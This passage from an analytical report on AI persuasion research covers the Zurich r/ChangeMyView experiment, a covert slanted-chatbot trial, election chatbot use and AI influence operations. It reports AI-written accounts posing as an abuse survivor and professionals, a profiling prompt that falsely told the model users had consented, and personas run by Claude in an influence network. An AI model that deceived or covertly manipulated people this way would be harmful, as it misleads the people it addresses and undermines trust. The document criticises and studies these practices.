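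Such an experiment needs many threads because deltas are rare. If 4.5% of ordinary challengers win one, as in the invented example, researchers would need about 480 replies of each kind to reliably detect a doubling of the rate. Detecting a rise to 6% would take about 3,500 of each. The forum is therefore better suited to finding large differences between persuaders than to choosing between two similar prompts.

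Existing threads can suggest what to test. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, built an AI system that proposes explanations for patterns in data and checks them against other measured factors. In their example, a researcher sees that longer counterarguments do better, notices that these also contain more citations, and tests length again with citations held constant. This can rule out some false leads, but it can't adjust for unrecorded factors, such as whether the poster read the reply.

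A delta rate can't replace any term in the formula for the effect per person reached, because the forum has no control group of similar posters who received no challenge. A rate of 4.5% per challenger therefore can't be read as a gain of 4.5 percentage points in support, even among people who wanted to hear the other side.

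## Judging a field experiment on a live platform

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView and counted the deltas (awards for changing someone's view) they won. The people they replied to had come to the forum for their own reasons, without pay, and didn't know they were in a study, so the experiment avoided most of what makes a survey artificial. The researchers reported that AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human users. But they didn't randomly assign any posts to human replies, and they left more than half of the posts the AI answered out of their analysis.

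### Three kinds of AI reply

The anonymous extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the experiment. The researchers used software to exclude posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the conditions by topic and readability.

In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had won deltas.

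For each post, the models wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a random delay centred on 15 minutes.

| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
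| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Random assignment supports comparisons among the three AI conditions. Knowing the poster's traits made no detectable difference. If the groups were about equal in size, the 1.2-point gap between personalised and generic replies could be off by 8 points either way, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the survey finding that personal information adds very little. The community-aligned replies did about half as well as the others. Training on winning comments may not explain the lower rate, because that condition used only GPT-4o, while the other two also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

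### The human comparison

The 2.7% figure is for ordinary users, who chose which posts to answer, when to answer them and how much to write. Some of these differences favour the humans, who could skip posts they had nothing to say about, whereas the AI answered whatever passed the filter. The researchers also credited a human comment with any delta awarded in the exchange beneath it.

Other differences favour the AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments, released by the forum's moderators, and found a median length of 226 words. Longer replies tend to win more deltas, and the human baseline covers every direct reply to a post, including one-line objections and clarifying questions.

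The 16 drafts make the comparison unfair as a test of whether models argue better than people, because most people write a single draft. They still belong in an estimate of what an AI system can do, since a campaign could easily generate 16 drafts and post one. Choosing among the drafts may not have helped much anyway, because language models are poor at predicting which replies win deltas.

Speed may be another advantage, because early challengers on the forum do much better than late ones. The researchers report that their results held when they controlled for the time between a post and its comments, and were consistent across topics and readability levels, so speed is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But a comment that arrives after 15 minutes may be the first on a quiet post and the twentieth on a busy one, so controlling for time doesn't fully control for a comment's position. The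 abstract also gives no adjusted rates, so we can't tell how much the gap shrank.

The researchers also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of these users and 98% of a group of experts, who had each won at least 30 deltas before that year began. This partly answers the objection about careless human replies, because people with that many deltas presumably put some effort into their comments. But the percentiles use the same AI success rates as the table, so anything that inflates those rates inflates the percentiles too. The abstract also says that this performance approaches thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI, but a count of forum deltas is far too little evidence for that claim.

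The team had enough posts to include a randomised human group. It commented on 1,061 posts, and reliably detecting a difference between 2.7% and the AI's average of 14.6% takes only about 90 in each group. It could have paid people to answer a random quarter of the posts, with a similar length and the same delay as the AI comments. Leaving another random group of posts alone would have shown whether an AI comment makes a thread more likely to end in a delta. The AI may sometimes just win a delta that a human would have earned with the same point an hour later.

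In the Zurich figures, AI's delta rate was 5.4 times that of people. This ratio isn't comparable with the one that Hackenburg and colleagues found for randomly chosen laypeople in their randomised experiments, which is about half as large but measures opinion shifts.

### The missing posts

The Zurich team excluded posts that were no longer on the forum, which left 478 of the 1,061 it had commented on. The three success rates average 14.6%, so if the groups were equal in size, the 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. If the 583 deleted posts produced none, the AI's success rate across all 1,061 posts was about 6.6%.

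That assumption may be too harsh. The team also gave the moderators a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is nearly twice the 70 or so deltas in the main analysis. The extra deltas may have come from deleted posts, from later comments in the same threads or from posts outside the analysis.

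| Deltas | Divided by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 | 478 posts that stayed up | 14.6% |
| About 70 | All 1,061 posts | 6.6% |
| 137 | All 1,061 posts | 12.9% |
| 137 | 1,783 comments | 7.7% |

The third row is a rough upper limit, since it assumes that each of the 137 deltas came from a different one of the 1,061 posts. The last row is close to the 6.6% but may not confirm it, since the match could be a coincidence. If the 1,783 comments include follow-up replies, that rate uses a different unit. The archive is also hard to reconcile with the abstract, because Jaidka and Ahmed found AI comments in 1,515 threads across five Reddit forums, far more than the abstract's 1,061 posts.

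Recalculating the ratio also requires knowing whether the 2.7% human baseline includes deleted posts, which isn't stated in the abstract. If it does, the ratio drops to 2.4. If it covers only surviving posts, and deleted posts had as many human comments each as the others but no deltas, the human rate falls to 1.2% and the ratio stays at 5.4.

The true ratio may well lie between those two figures. Deleted posts were open for less time, so they probably attracted fewer human comments than other posts, but the AI usually left one comment on each post, deleted or not. If so, adding the deleted posts back would lower the AI's rate by more than the human rate.

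Dropping these posts can also distort the comparison among the AI conditions, as dropout can in a survey. If the personalised replies unsettled some posters enough that they deleted their threads, the posts left in that condition would belong to people who had taken the reply well. The abstract doesn't include the number of posts dropped from each condition.

After all these adjustments, the AI's comments probably still did better than the average human comment, but the size of their advantage is too uncertain to use in an estimate.

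### Invented lives

The AI accounts also claimed false personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a personal history. They checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. By a broader measure, 64.7% of comments appealed to invented first-hand experience, while only 3.9% cited formal credentials.

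These stories came from the researchers' instructions. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a prompt that banned lying about facts and real events but let the model make up a persona with past experiences. He argues that the experiment may therefore show only that debaters, human or machine, who can invent personal stories beat those who stick to the truth.

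An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose comments with a false identity won deltas 22% of the time and the rest 9% of the time. If 42.9% of comments were in the first group, the overall rate would be 14.6%, the average the Zurich team reported. An AI that told the truth about itself would then have a success rate of 9%, well above the human baseline but far below the reported average.

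The real rates could just as plausibly be equal. The archive doesn't show which condition a comment belonged to, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not link the identity claims to deltas. Some human users presumably invent stories too. In the Yale survey experiment, a chatbot that pretended to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was AI, but claiming to be human is a much smaller claim than saying you survived an assault. A fourth condition that banned made-up personas would have separated the effect of argument quality from the effect of the lies.

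The missing condition matters when the result is used to forecast a campaign. A candidate's official chatbot can't pretend to be a trauma counsellor without a serious risk of scandal, so the forecast should use the honest rate. A covert influence operation doesn't face that restraint, so the personas make the experiment more realistic for forecasting its effects.

### Consent, deception and profiling

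The team first contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. They objected to the false identities, the collection of personal details, and the secret use of AI, which broke the forum's rules. They also said the team had moved to personalised arguments without a further ethical review.

None of the users had agreed to anything, but according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told the model in the profiling prompt that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

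The researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but defended the study. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that they had read every comment to keep out harmful ones. They also pointed out that people post on the forum because they want others to challenge their views.

The argument against disclosure has some force, because a labelled comment can't show how people respond to AI they don't know about, and malicious users won't label theirs. But it justifies only hiding that AI wrote the comments. The researchers could have tested undisclosed AI without inventing an abuse survivor or guessing a stranger's ethnicity. Their checks on content also seem to have been loose. The researchers say in a press report archived by the AI Incident Database that none of the comments advocated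 harmful positions, but The Decoder describes one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on users believing they are arguing with people. Debriefing individual participants does little to restore a community's trust.

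The university's ethics commission first responded by giving the lead researcher a formal warning. It judged the risks to be minimal and told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The abstract says that the ethics committee had approved the study, but a university spokesperson described the committee's opinion as non-binding advice. According to the spokesperson, the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and urged the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full.

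Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit also refined its automated detection tools. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised a stricter review process that would involve online communities before experiments begin.

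The secrecy also weakened the evidence. The team couldn't survey posters beforehand or ask them weeks later whether they still held their new views. It also couldn't confirm that every poster was human. Because the team never published the full study, outsiders can't check the deleted posts, the adjusted rates or the effect of the personas.

### Awards from a bot

Another Reddit experiment also ran without informed consent, but the stakes were far lower. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave users a badge worth a dollar, with a short message that either praised their logic, empathy or moral integrity or said they had won a lottery. Half of the awards came from an account that looked human and half from one that called itself a bot. A control group received nothing.

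The sample contained 2,442 users in nine groups. The researchers avoided political forums and screened out sensitive topics such as illness and grief. The study still involved some deception, because the supposedly human account was automated and the praise had nothing to do with what the user had written. The team plans to tell users about the study in a public post when it publishes the results.

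No award clearly increased how much people wrote over the next 12 hours. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to reduce it, with a p-value of 0.009 for the total number of words. Oda and colleagues report that they dropped their planned correction for multiple tests. Comparing eight kinds of award with the control group on that measure would normally require a p-value below about 0.006, so the apparent reduction may be due to chance.

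An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards did encourage people to contribute. It had a larger sample in each group and used anonymous awards, and Reddit has since redesigned its award system. Reddit also changed how it notified users of awards midway through Oda and colleagues' data collection. A field result can therefore go out of date when a company changes a feature.

The study bears only indirectly on AI persuasion. A badge with a compliment contains no argument, and the researchers measured activity, not opinions. They also chose relatively inexperienced users, some of whom may never have noticed the award. The study suggests that a small gesture from a bot does little, but a reply that rebuts someone's reasoning is a different kind of influence. Oda and colleagues make the same distinction, warning that people may be less resistant to schemes that imitate human conversation. Users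 were more likely to send a private reply to the human-looking account than to the bot, so labelling an account as a bot may matter more when the aim is to start a conversation.

### Asking people first

Researchers could run a version of the Zurich experiment with permission. The ChangeMyView moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. Posters could volunteer for a three-month study in which some of the replies to their threads would come from AI. They would not learn which ones until the end. The researchers would randomly assign each thread to receive an AI reply, a reply from a paid human or no extra reply. They could also survey the volunteers before and after.

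Volunteers might be more suspicious than ordinary posters and differ from them in other ways. If nobody could tell AI replies from human ones, suspicion would affect both groups alike and the comparison would remain fair, though both kinds of reply might persuade less than usual.

How much participants learn in advance can change the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy positions, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every position by an estimated 2 points or more. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made little difference.

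A consent form that mentions AI should therefore distort the measurement less than one that reveals the persuasive aim. Researchers can withhold the aim and explain it afterwards if an ethics committee agrees that the risk is low. If platforms or governments require real campaigns to disclose their intent, the smaller effect measured when participants know the aim is the right one to use.

Browser extensions offer another way to get consent, because people have to install them. An extension could randomly add an AI-written reply under certain posts and record what the participant reads and clicks. Only the participant would see the reply, which protects bystanders who haven't consented and keeps the treatment from spreading to the control group. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that an extension can't affect what the platform distributes, may stop working when the site changes, and may attract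 unusual participants.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues see more promise in open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own versions of the app or the feed. Users who switch to the researchers' version can read about the study and agree to it at that point. The researchers can then randomly vary what people see and measure things that platforms don't normally share, such as how long someone spends reading a post. Condom-Tibau's team rates this approach highly for realism, and better than secret experiments on closed platforms for compliance with ethical and legal rules. But it requires considerable technical skill, and the need to opt in limits the number of participants.

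Where the AI's posts appeared would matter in a test of AI persuasion. Publishing them on Bluesky would make them visible to everyone, including people who had never heard of the study. Showing them only inside the researchers' app would avoid this, but participants might notice that nobody else was replying to the posts.

### When an ad platform chooses the audience

Buying ads seems to avoid much of the problem of consent, since people expect advertisers to try to persuade them. Ad platforms also reach millions of people and report clicks and purchases automatically. But comparing two ads isn't necessarily a randomised experiment, even if the researcher gives both the same budget and target audience.

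The best-known dispute over how to judge these experiments concerns psychological targeting. For *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran ads that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. They used people's "likes" to find audiences that were probably extraverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experiences, and wrote ads to suit each type. Ads that matched the audience's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that did not.

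In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook had not randomly assigned users to the ads. Its software learns who tends to respond to each ad and shows the ad to more people like them. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people within it.

Suppose an audience contains frequent clickers, who click on 2% of all ads, and rare clickers, who click on 0.5%. Two ads are equally good, but the platform gives frequent clickers 60% of the first ad's impressions and only 40% of the second's. The first ad gets a click rate of 1.4% (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5) and the second gets 1.1%. The first looks 27% more effective, although each group clicks on both ads at the same rate. A larger sample would not remove this error, because it comes from who saw each ad.

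Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, since the matched ads did well with opposite personality types, but without random assignment the data can't rule the software out. The same problem would affect a campaign that compared clicks on AI-written and human-written ads. It also affects the comparison between Chen and colleagues' paid and unpaid Meta ads, where some of the difference in uptake may come from Meta showing the ads to different people.

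Researchers can restore random assignment by randomly choosing who is eligible to see an ad. Coppock, Green and Porter did this by assigning whole areas. Some platforms will also hold back a random group of users from a campaign. The fair comparison is then between everyone eligible, including those who never saw the ad, and everyone held back. Counting only the eligible people who saw the ad would undo the randomization, because the platform chose who saw it. Clicks are a poor measure of persuasion, since someone may click on a political ad because it made them angry, so researchers still need a survey or vote totals.

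### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

A randomised field experiment from November 2026 comes closer to showing what AI persuasion does in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 participants over eight weeks. Some used a chatbot built for the study that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version. A third group used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

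The eight weeks of hidden persuasion by the slanted assistant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion therefore had between 5% and 9% of the effect of the open conversation, which was about as persuasive as the chatbots in the larger survey experiments.

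With three equal groups and no adjustment for earlier opinions, the estimate of 0.034 could be off by about 0.09 in either direction. Even at the top of that range, two months of hidden persuasion would have had only a third of the effect of one open conversation. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a political slant builds up through repeated use, and it suggests very little buildup, at least in this form.

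The two groups did not receive the same message in different settings, so the ratio isn't quite a discount factor. The hidden version depended on participants raising the subject, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. An assistant that steered conversations toward politics might have more effect, though users would be more likely to notice. Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the risk because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That argument applies best to general-purpose assistants, because a voter who chooses to question a candidate's chatbot has already agreed to the kind of conversation that had the large effect.

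Kalla's participants were at least using a chatbot as part of a study, unlike the posters in the Zurich team's experiment. They still can't have agreed to the persuasion in advance, because it was hidden. But the design gave the researcher a proper control group and a measure of opinions without the use of fictional abuse survivors.

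## Interpreting evidence from real elections

Participants in Kalla's eight-week experiment gave their opinions on an economic policy, and no election depended on their answers. Evidence on AI's role in real elections includes survey experiments during campaigns, figures on how many voters consult chatbots, figures from campaigns that use AI to text voters, and reports on covert influence operations. Of these, only the survey experiments measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

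### Survey experiments run before polling day

Survey experiments run during a campaign, like those of Lin and colleagues, involve voters who will soon act on their opinions, but the exposure is still forced.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested AI-written warnings about false rumours of election fraud. They surveyed 5,432 registered US voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024, and 4,385 of them again about a week after the election. Some participants received a warning that refuted the rumours, either as an article or in a structured chat with GPT-4o. A control group received AI-written material on neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles containing false claims, for example that a state's voter rolls listed people more than 150 years old.

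The table shows the difference between the warned group and the control group on scales from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rumours in the warning | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Agreement with rumours on a different topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. The effects are small, and part of the main one depends on the study having participants read false articles. After reading them, the control group agreed with the rumours about 0.19 points more than before, while the warned group agreed about 0.13 points less. More than half of the 0.32-point difference therefore came from the warning preventing the articles from increasing agreement. The warning would do less for a voter who never sees the rumour.

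The increase in confidence from the warning may have disappeared after the election, or the election outcome may have hidden it. After Trump won, Republicans' confidence in the count rose by roughly a point relative to other people's, about six times the warning's original effect. In any experiment that spans an election, the outcome can hide a message's effect because it can move opinions much more than the message does.

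A plain-text article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, but only 624 people were assigned the article, compared with 4,808 for the chatbot. Judging from the precision of the overall result, the estimated gap between the two formats could be off by about a third of a point either way, which is as large as the whole effect. The experiment can therefore rule out that the chatbot is several times as effective as the article, but not that it is 50% more effective.

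Even these paid participants did not all pay attention. When Linegar and colleagues left out people who had sent the chatbot fewer than three messages or spent under five seconds on the article, the estimated effects grew. About a third of the 8,093 people assigned to a group are missing from the main results, because they quit or because the polling company removed them for reasons such as answering too quickly.

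### How many voters ask chatbots

The best figure for the 2026 US midterms is from the Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which reports that 8% of adults, or roughly 20 million people, were asking chatbots for election information in mid-October. Other polls asked different questions. Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* gives a baseline from the year before. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* covers AI use for politics in general, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) covers plans to use AI, and Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* covers whether voters had ever used AI for politics.

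| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | August 2025 | They get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 9% of adults |
| Verasight | March 2026 | They use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, however rarely | About 44% of adults |
| Caucus AI | May 2026 | They are likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% of registered voters |
| Anchor Change | May 2026 | They have used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter | 9% of voters |
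| Van Green | October 2026 | They are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% of adults |

Differences in question wording probably explain much of the range. Someone who once asked a chatbot about a tariff counts in the 44% but not in the 8%. People also tend to plan more than they do, which may be why 15% of voters said in May that they expected to ask about candidates. Pew's October figure deserves the most weight because it describes current use just before the vote and Pew selects its panel at random. But only about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit end up answering a given survey, and those who do may be unusually interested in public affairs.

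A Pew survey covered in a local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), included 427 people who had used chatbots for this purpose. Of these, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, and their requests for voting suggestions give an assistant the most direct chance to affect a vote.

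Adults under 50 were almost three times as likely as older adults to ask chatbots about the election (11% to 4%). Comparing the votes of chatbot users with everyone else's would therefore partly mean comparing younger voters with older ones. In the May poll, undecided voters were less likely to plan on using a chatbot (9%) than people who had already chosen the Democrats (15%) or the Republicans (17%). Caucus AI found that undecided voters planned to use every source of information less, so assistants may miss many of the voters campaigns most want to reach.

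British figures are higher. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) estimates that up to 13% of eligible voters consulted a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. For the 2026 elections, including Scotland's, Anchor Change cites a finding that one in five UK adults used a chatbot or an AI search service. Because the second figure includes AI search, comparing the two doesn't show how fast chatbot use grew.

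Many more people see AI-written text without opening a chatbot. In the May poll, 62% of voters planned to learn about candidates through Google Search, which often puts an AI summary above the results. But that figure overstates exposure to AI during the campaign. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that from early February, many Google searches about elections returned only a list of links.

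### What audits found in the answers

States United, a US group that works on elections, put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers collected 402 answers and found no errors. At least 79 of these were only lists of links, which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. That leaves at most 323 other answers, too few to rule out a true error rate of about 1%.

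Accurate answers were often incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 89% of the time, mostly because it missed candidates in crowded races such as Arizona's. Such omissions could affect votes without any false statement or argument, since few people vote for someone they have never heard of. They would presumably hurt minor candidates most.

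Other audits gave much worse results. The newsletter Anchor Change describes one by the think tank Demos, in which AI services answered 34% of questions about three Scottish constituencies with misinformation. They invented scandals and wrongly told voters to bring identification. In another audit, by the company Forum AI, experts judged more than 12,500 answers from four popular chatbots and found that about 90% of those on the midterms were flawed. The newsletter's author was one of the experts.

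The 90% and 0% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Forum AI counted an answer as flawed if it had a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. States United checked only factual claims, and its questions were mostly about procedures that official websites explain. Scottish constituencies get less coverage than US states, so the models had less information to draw on.

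In estimates of a chatbot's influence on an election, which party its errors favour matters more than how many it makes. If its errors favour both parties equally, its users are misinformed but neither party gains much. A small, consistent lean across millions of conversations could have a larger effect. On the eve of the midterms, McQue reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). To estimate the effect of those recommendations, we would need to know how often chatbots made them, for which party, and how many users followed them.

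### Why uptake matters less for assistants

A campaign's chatbot has much less effect when few people use it, but a voter who opens ChatGPT to compare two candidates has already started a conversation. Researchers can ask a random sample of people whether they have had such conversations, rather than guess how many would accept a campaign's offer to chat. These users also chose to talk for their own reasons, so an experiment on them would avoid much of the doubt about whether paid participants resemble volunteers.

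The next uncertainty is what the assistant says. Survey experiments mostly test chatbots that are told to win the argument, whereas a voter who asks a general-purpose assistant about a candidate usually gets something closer to a summary. Velez, Green and Sevi (2025) found that chatbots that give voting advice "inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters". Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to AI raised political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. Multiplying the 8% by the effect of a chatbot built to persuade would therefore give far too high an estimate.

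A chatbot can also affect votes by agreeing with users. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that fits a user's existing leanings, leaving them more confident without having learned more (*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). This would change few votes between candidates but might raise turnout, an effect that a survey measuring only candidate preference would not detect.

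### Campaigns that text voters with AI

Campaigns' AI texting is much closer to the chatbots in the experiments, because the campaign wants to win support. Usually, a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone replies. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reports that one company, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached roughly 50 by July 2026, half its target for the year. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos builds its chatbots from material such as a candidate's website and past remarks, and that voters can text the number again at any point in the campaign.

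Two organisations have disclosed how many people respond.

| Who reported it | Reached | Responded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, a texting company | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% of texts |
| Defend Our Courts, a campaign group, in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race | More than 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 replies | About 0.9% of people |

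Vector Political also told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, which looks inconsistent with the first row. Both could be true if each person received several texts. For example, if 500,000 people received five texts each, that would make 2.5 million texts, and 25,000 conversations would be 5% of the people contacted. The company may also count a reply such as "stop" as a response but not as a conversation. Either rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the denominator is texts or people.

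The Wisconsin figure of 0.9%, which Defend Our Courts gave to Wisconsin Public Radio, has a clearer denominator. The group texted voters it had identified as undecided and offered them a virtual assistant that would answer questions about Chris Taylor, the candidate the group supported. The figure matches the uptake of Chen and colleagues' paid Meta ad, though the ad's figure includes only people who wrote at least twice. Because the two settings are so different, their similar results make around 1% a more reasonable starting estimate of uptake than it was with the ad alone.

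Most of these exchanges are probably short. Vector Political says that 10% to 20% of the people who engage continue for ten or more texts, which would mean 2,000 to 6,000 long conversations out of 2.5 million texts.

AI has little influence over how many people reply to political texts, since it usually joins the conversation only after they reply. Voters receive so many of these texts that they ignore them, and phones now filter some out of the main inbox. A founder quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* says, on what the founder calls anecdotal evidence, that some people reply more readily when they know they are talking to AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no such difference in stated willingness. Campaigns in California and North Dakota have to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message anyway.

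All of these numbers come from companies that sell the service or groups that use it, and none of them measures persuasion. Vendors told NPR that their clients prefer not to go public, so the campaigns we hear about may not be typical. Defend Our Courts raised $5 million to support three justices in Pennsylvania in 2025, and all three won, but without a test we can't tell from those wins what the money achieved, let alone what a chatbot would have added.

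### Covert operations

AI developers publish reports on networks that secretly use their models to influence politics. OpenAI's report of May 2024 described five such operations, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (operations that trigger a policy response or call for violence). In August 2024 the company removed accounts from an Iranian operation that had written about the US presidential race, and said that most of the social media posts it found had received few or no likes, shares or comments. By October it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, and reported that none of the election-related ones had gone viral or built a lasting audience.

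In the spring of 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas and to decide when each should like, share or comment on real users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their content went viral, but Anthropic thought the operators were aiming for long-term engagement instead.

In November 2024 the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security reported no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US election. It attributed this mainly to a lack of data on how such content affects voters, so the finding is only weak evidence that there was no effect.

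Low engagement limits how large an effect could be. Suppose an operation's posts receive 100,000 views, each from a different voter, and change the vote of one viewer in a hundred. Those 1,000 votes would be negligible in a national election but might decide a close local race if all the viewers lived there.

Developers rarely know how many views a post received, and likes are a poor proxy because most people who read a post don't react to it. The reports also cover only operations that someone caught. The University of Zurich's secret accounts on ChangeMyView, for example, became known only because the researchers wrote to the moderators. Developers can't see what people do with an open model on their own computers, so a careful operator who used one would not appear in these reports. Developers also have a commercial interest in finding that misuse of their products achieved little, although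 they did choose to publish the cases.

Some influence might bypass social media audiences. In Forum AI's audit, about 15% of chatbot answers cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet, rising to 35% for answers on foreign policy. A propaganda article with no human readers could therefore reach voters if a chatbot finds it and repeats its claims, and counting likes would not detect that exposure. A citation alone doesn't mean that the answer repeated anything false.

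Researchers can get better evidence than developers' threat reports provide by measuring both what people saw and their later opinions. Eady and colleagues (2023) did this for Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or voting behaviour. However, the campaign predates modern AI, and the study had no random assignment.

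### Why vote totals can't settle the question

Researchers could not detect a chatbot's effect in an election result even if they had perfect records of who talked to it. If the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had become 5 percentage points more likely to vote for Taylor, she would have gained 500 votes. Turnout, the weather and the rest of the campaign can easily change a statewide total by more than that.

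A randomised trial could separate the chatbot's effect from these other influences, but it has to be large enough to tell a small effect from chance. For two equal groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is:

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²**

Here *p* is the share of people who would support the candidate anyway, and *d* is the effect to be detected, written as a fraction (0.05 for 5 percentage points). The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *d*. If the electorate is evenly split, *p* is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 3.92 ÷ d².

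| Effect to detect | People needed in each group | A case that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | About 1,600 | Everyone in the treatment group talks to the chatbot and support rises by 5 points |
| 1 percentage point | About 39,000 | 20% talk to it, with the same effect |
| 0.05 percentage points | About 16 million | 1% talk to it, with the same effect |

Because the formula squares the effect, a trial with low uptake needs a much larger sample. If uptake falls from 100% to 1%, the effect per person reached falls to a hundredth, and the trial has to be 10,000 times as large.

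These figures assume that researchers know how each person voted. Ballots are secret, so a trial that relies on official results has to randomly assign whole precincts and compare their totals. Neighbours tend to vote alike, so 1,000 voters in one precinct provide much less information than 1,000 scattered across a state. To account for this, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of voters per precinct and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With 1,000 voters per precinct and a *ρ* of 0.05, the multiplier is about 51, so detecting even a 1-point effect takes about 2 million voters in each group. Adjusting for how each precinct voted last time can greatly reduce that number, but an effect of 0.05 points would still be too small to detect.

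### What a registered trial could show

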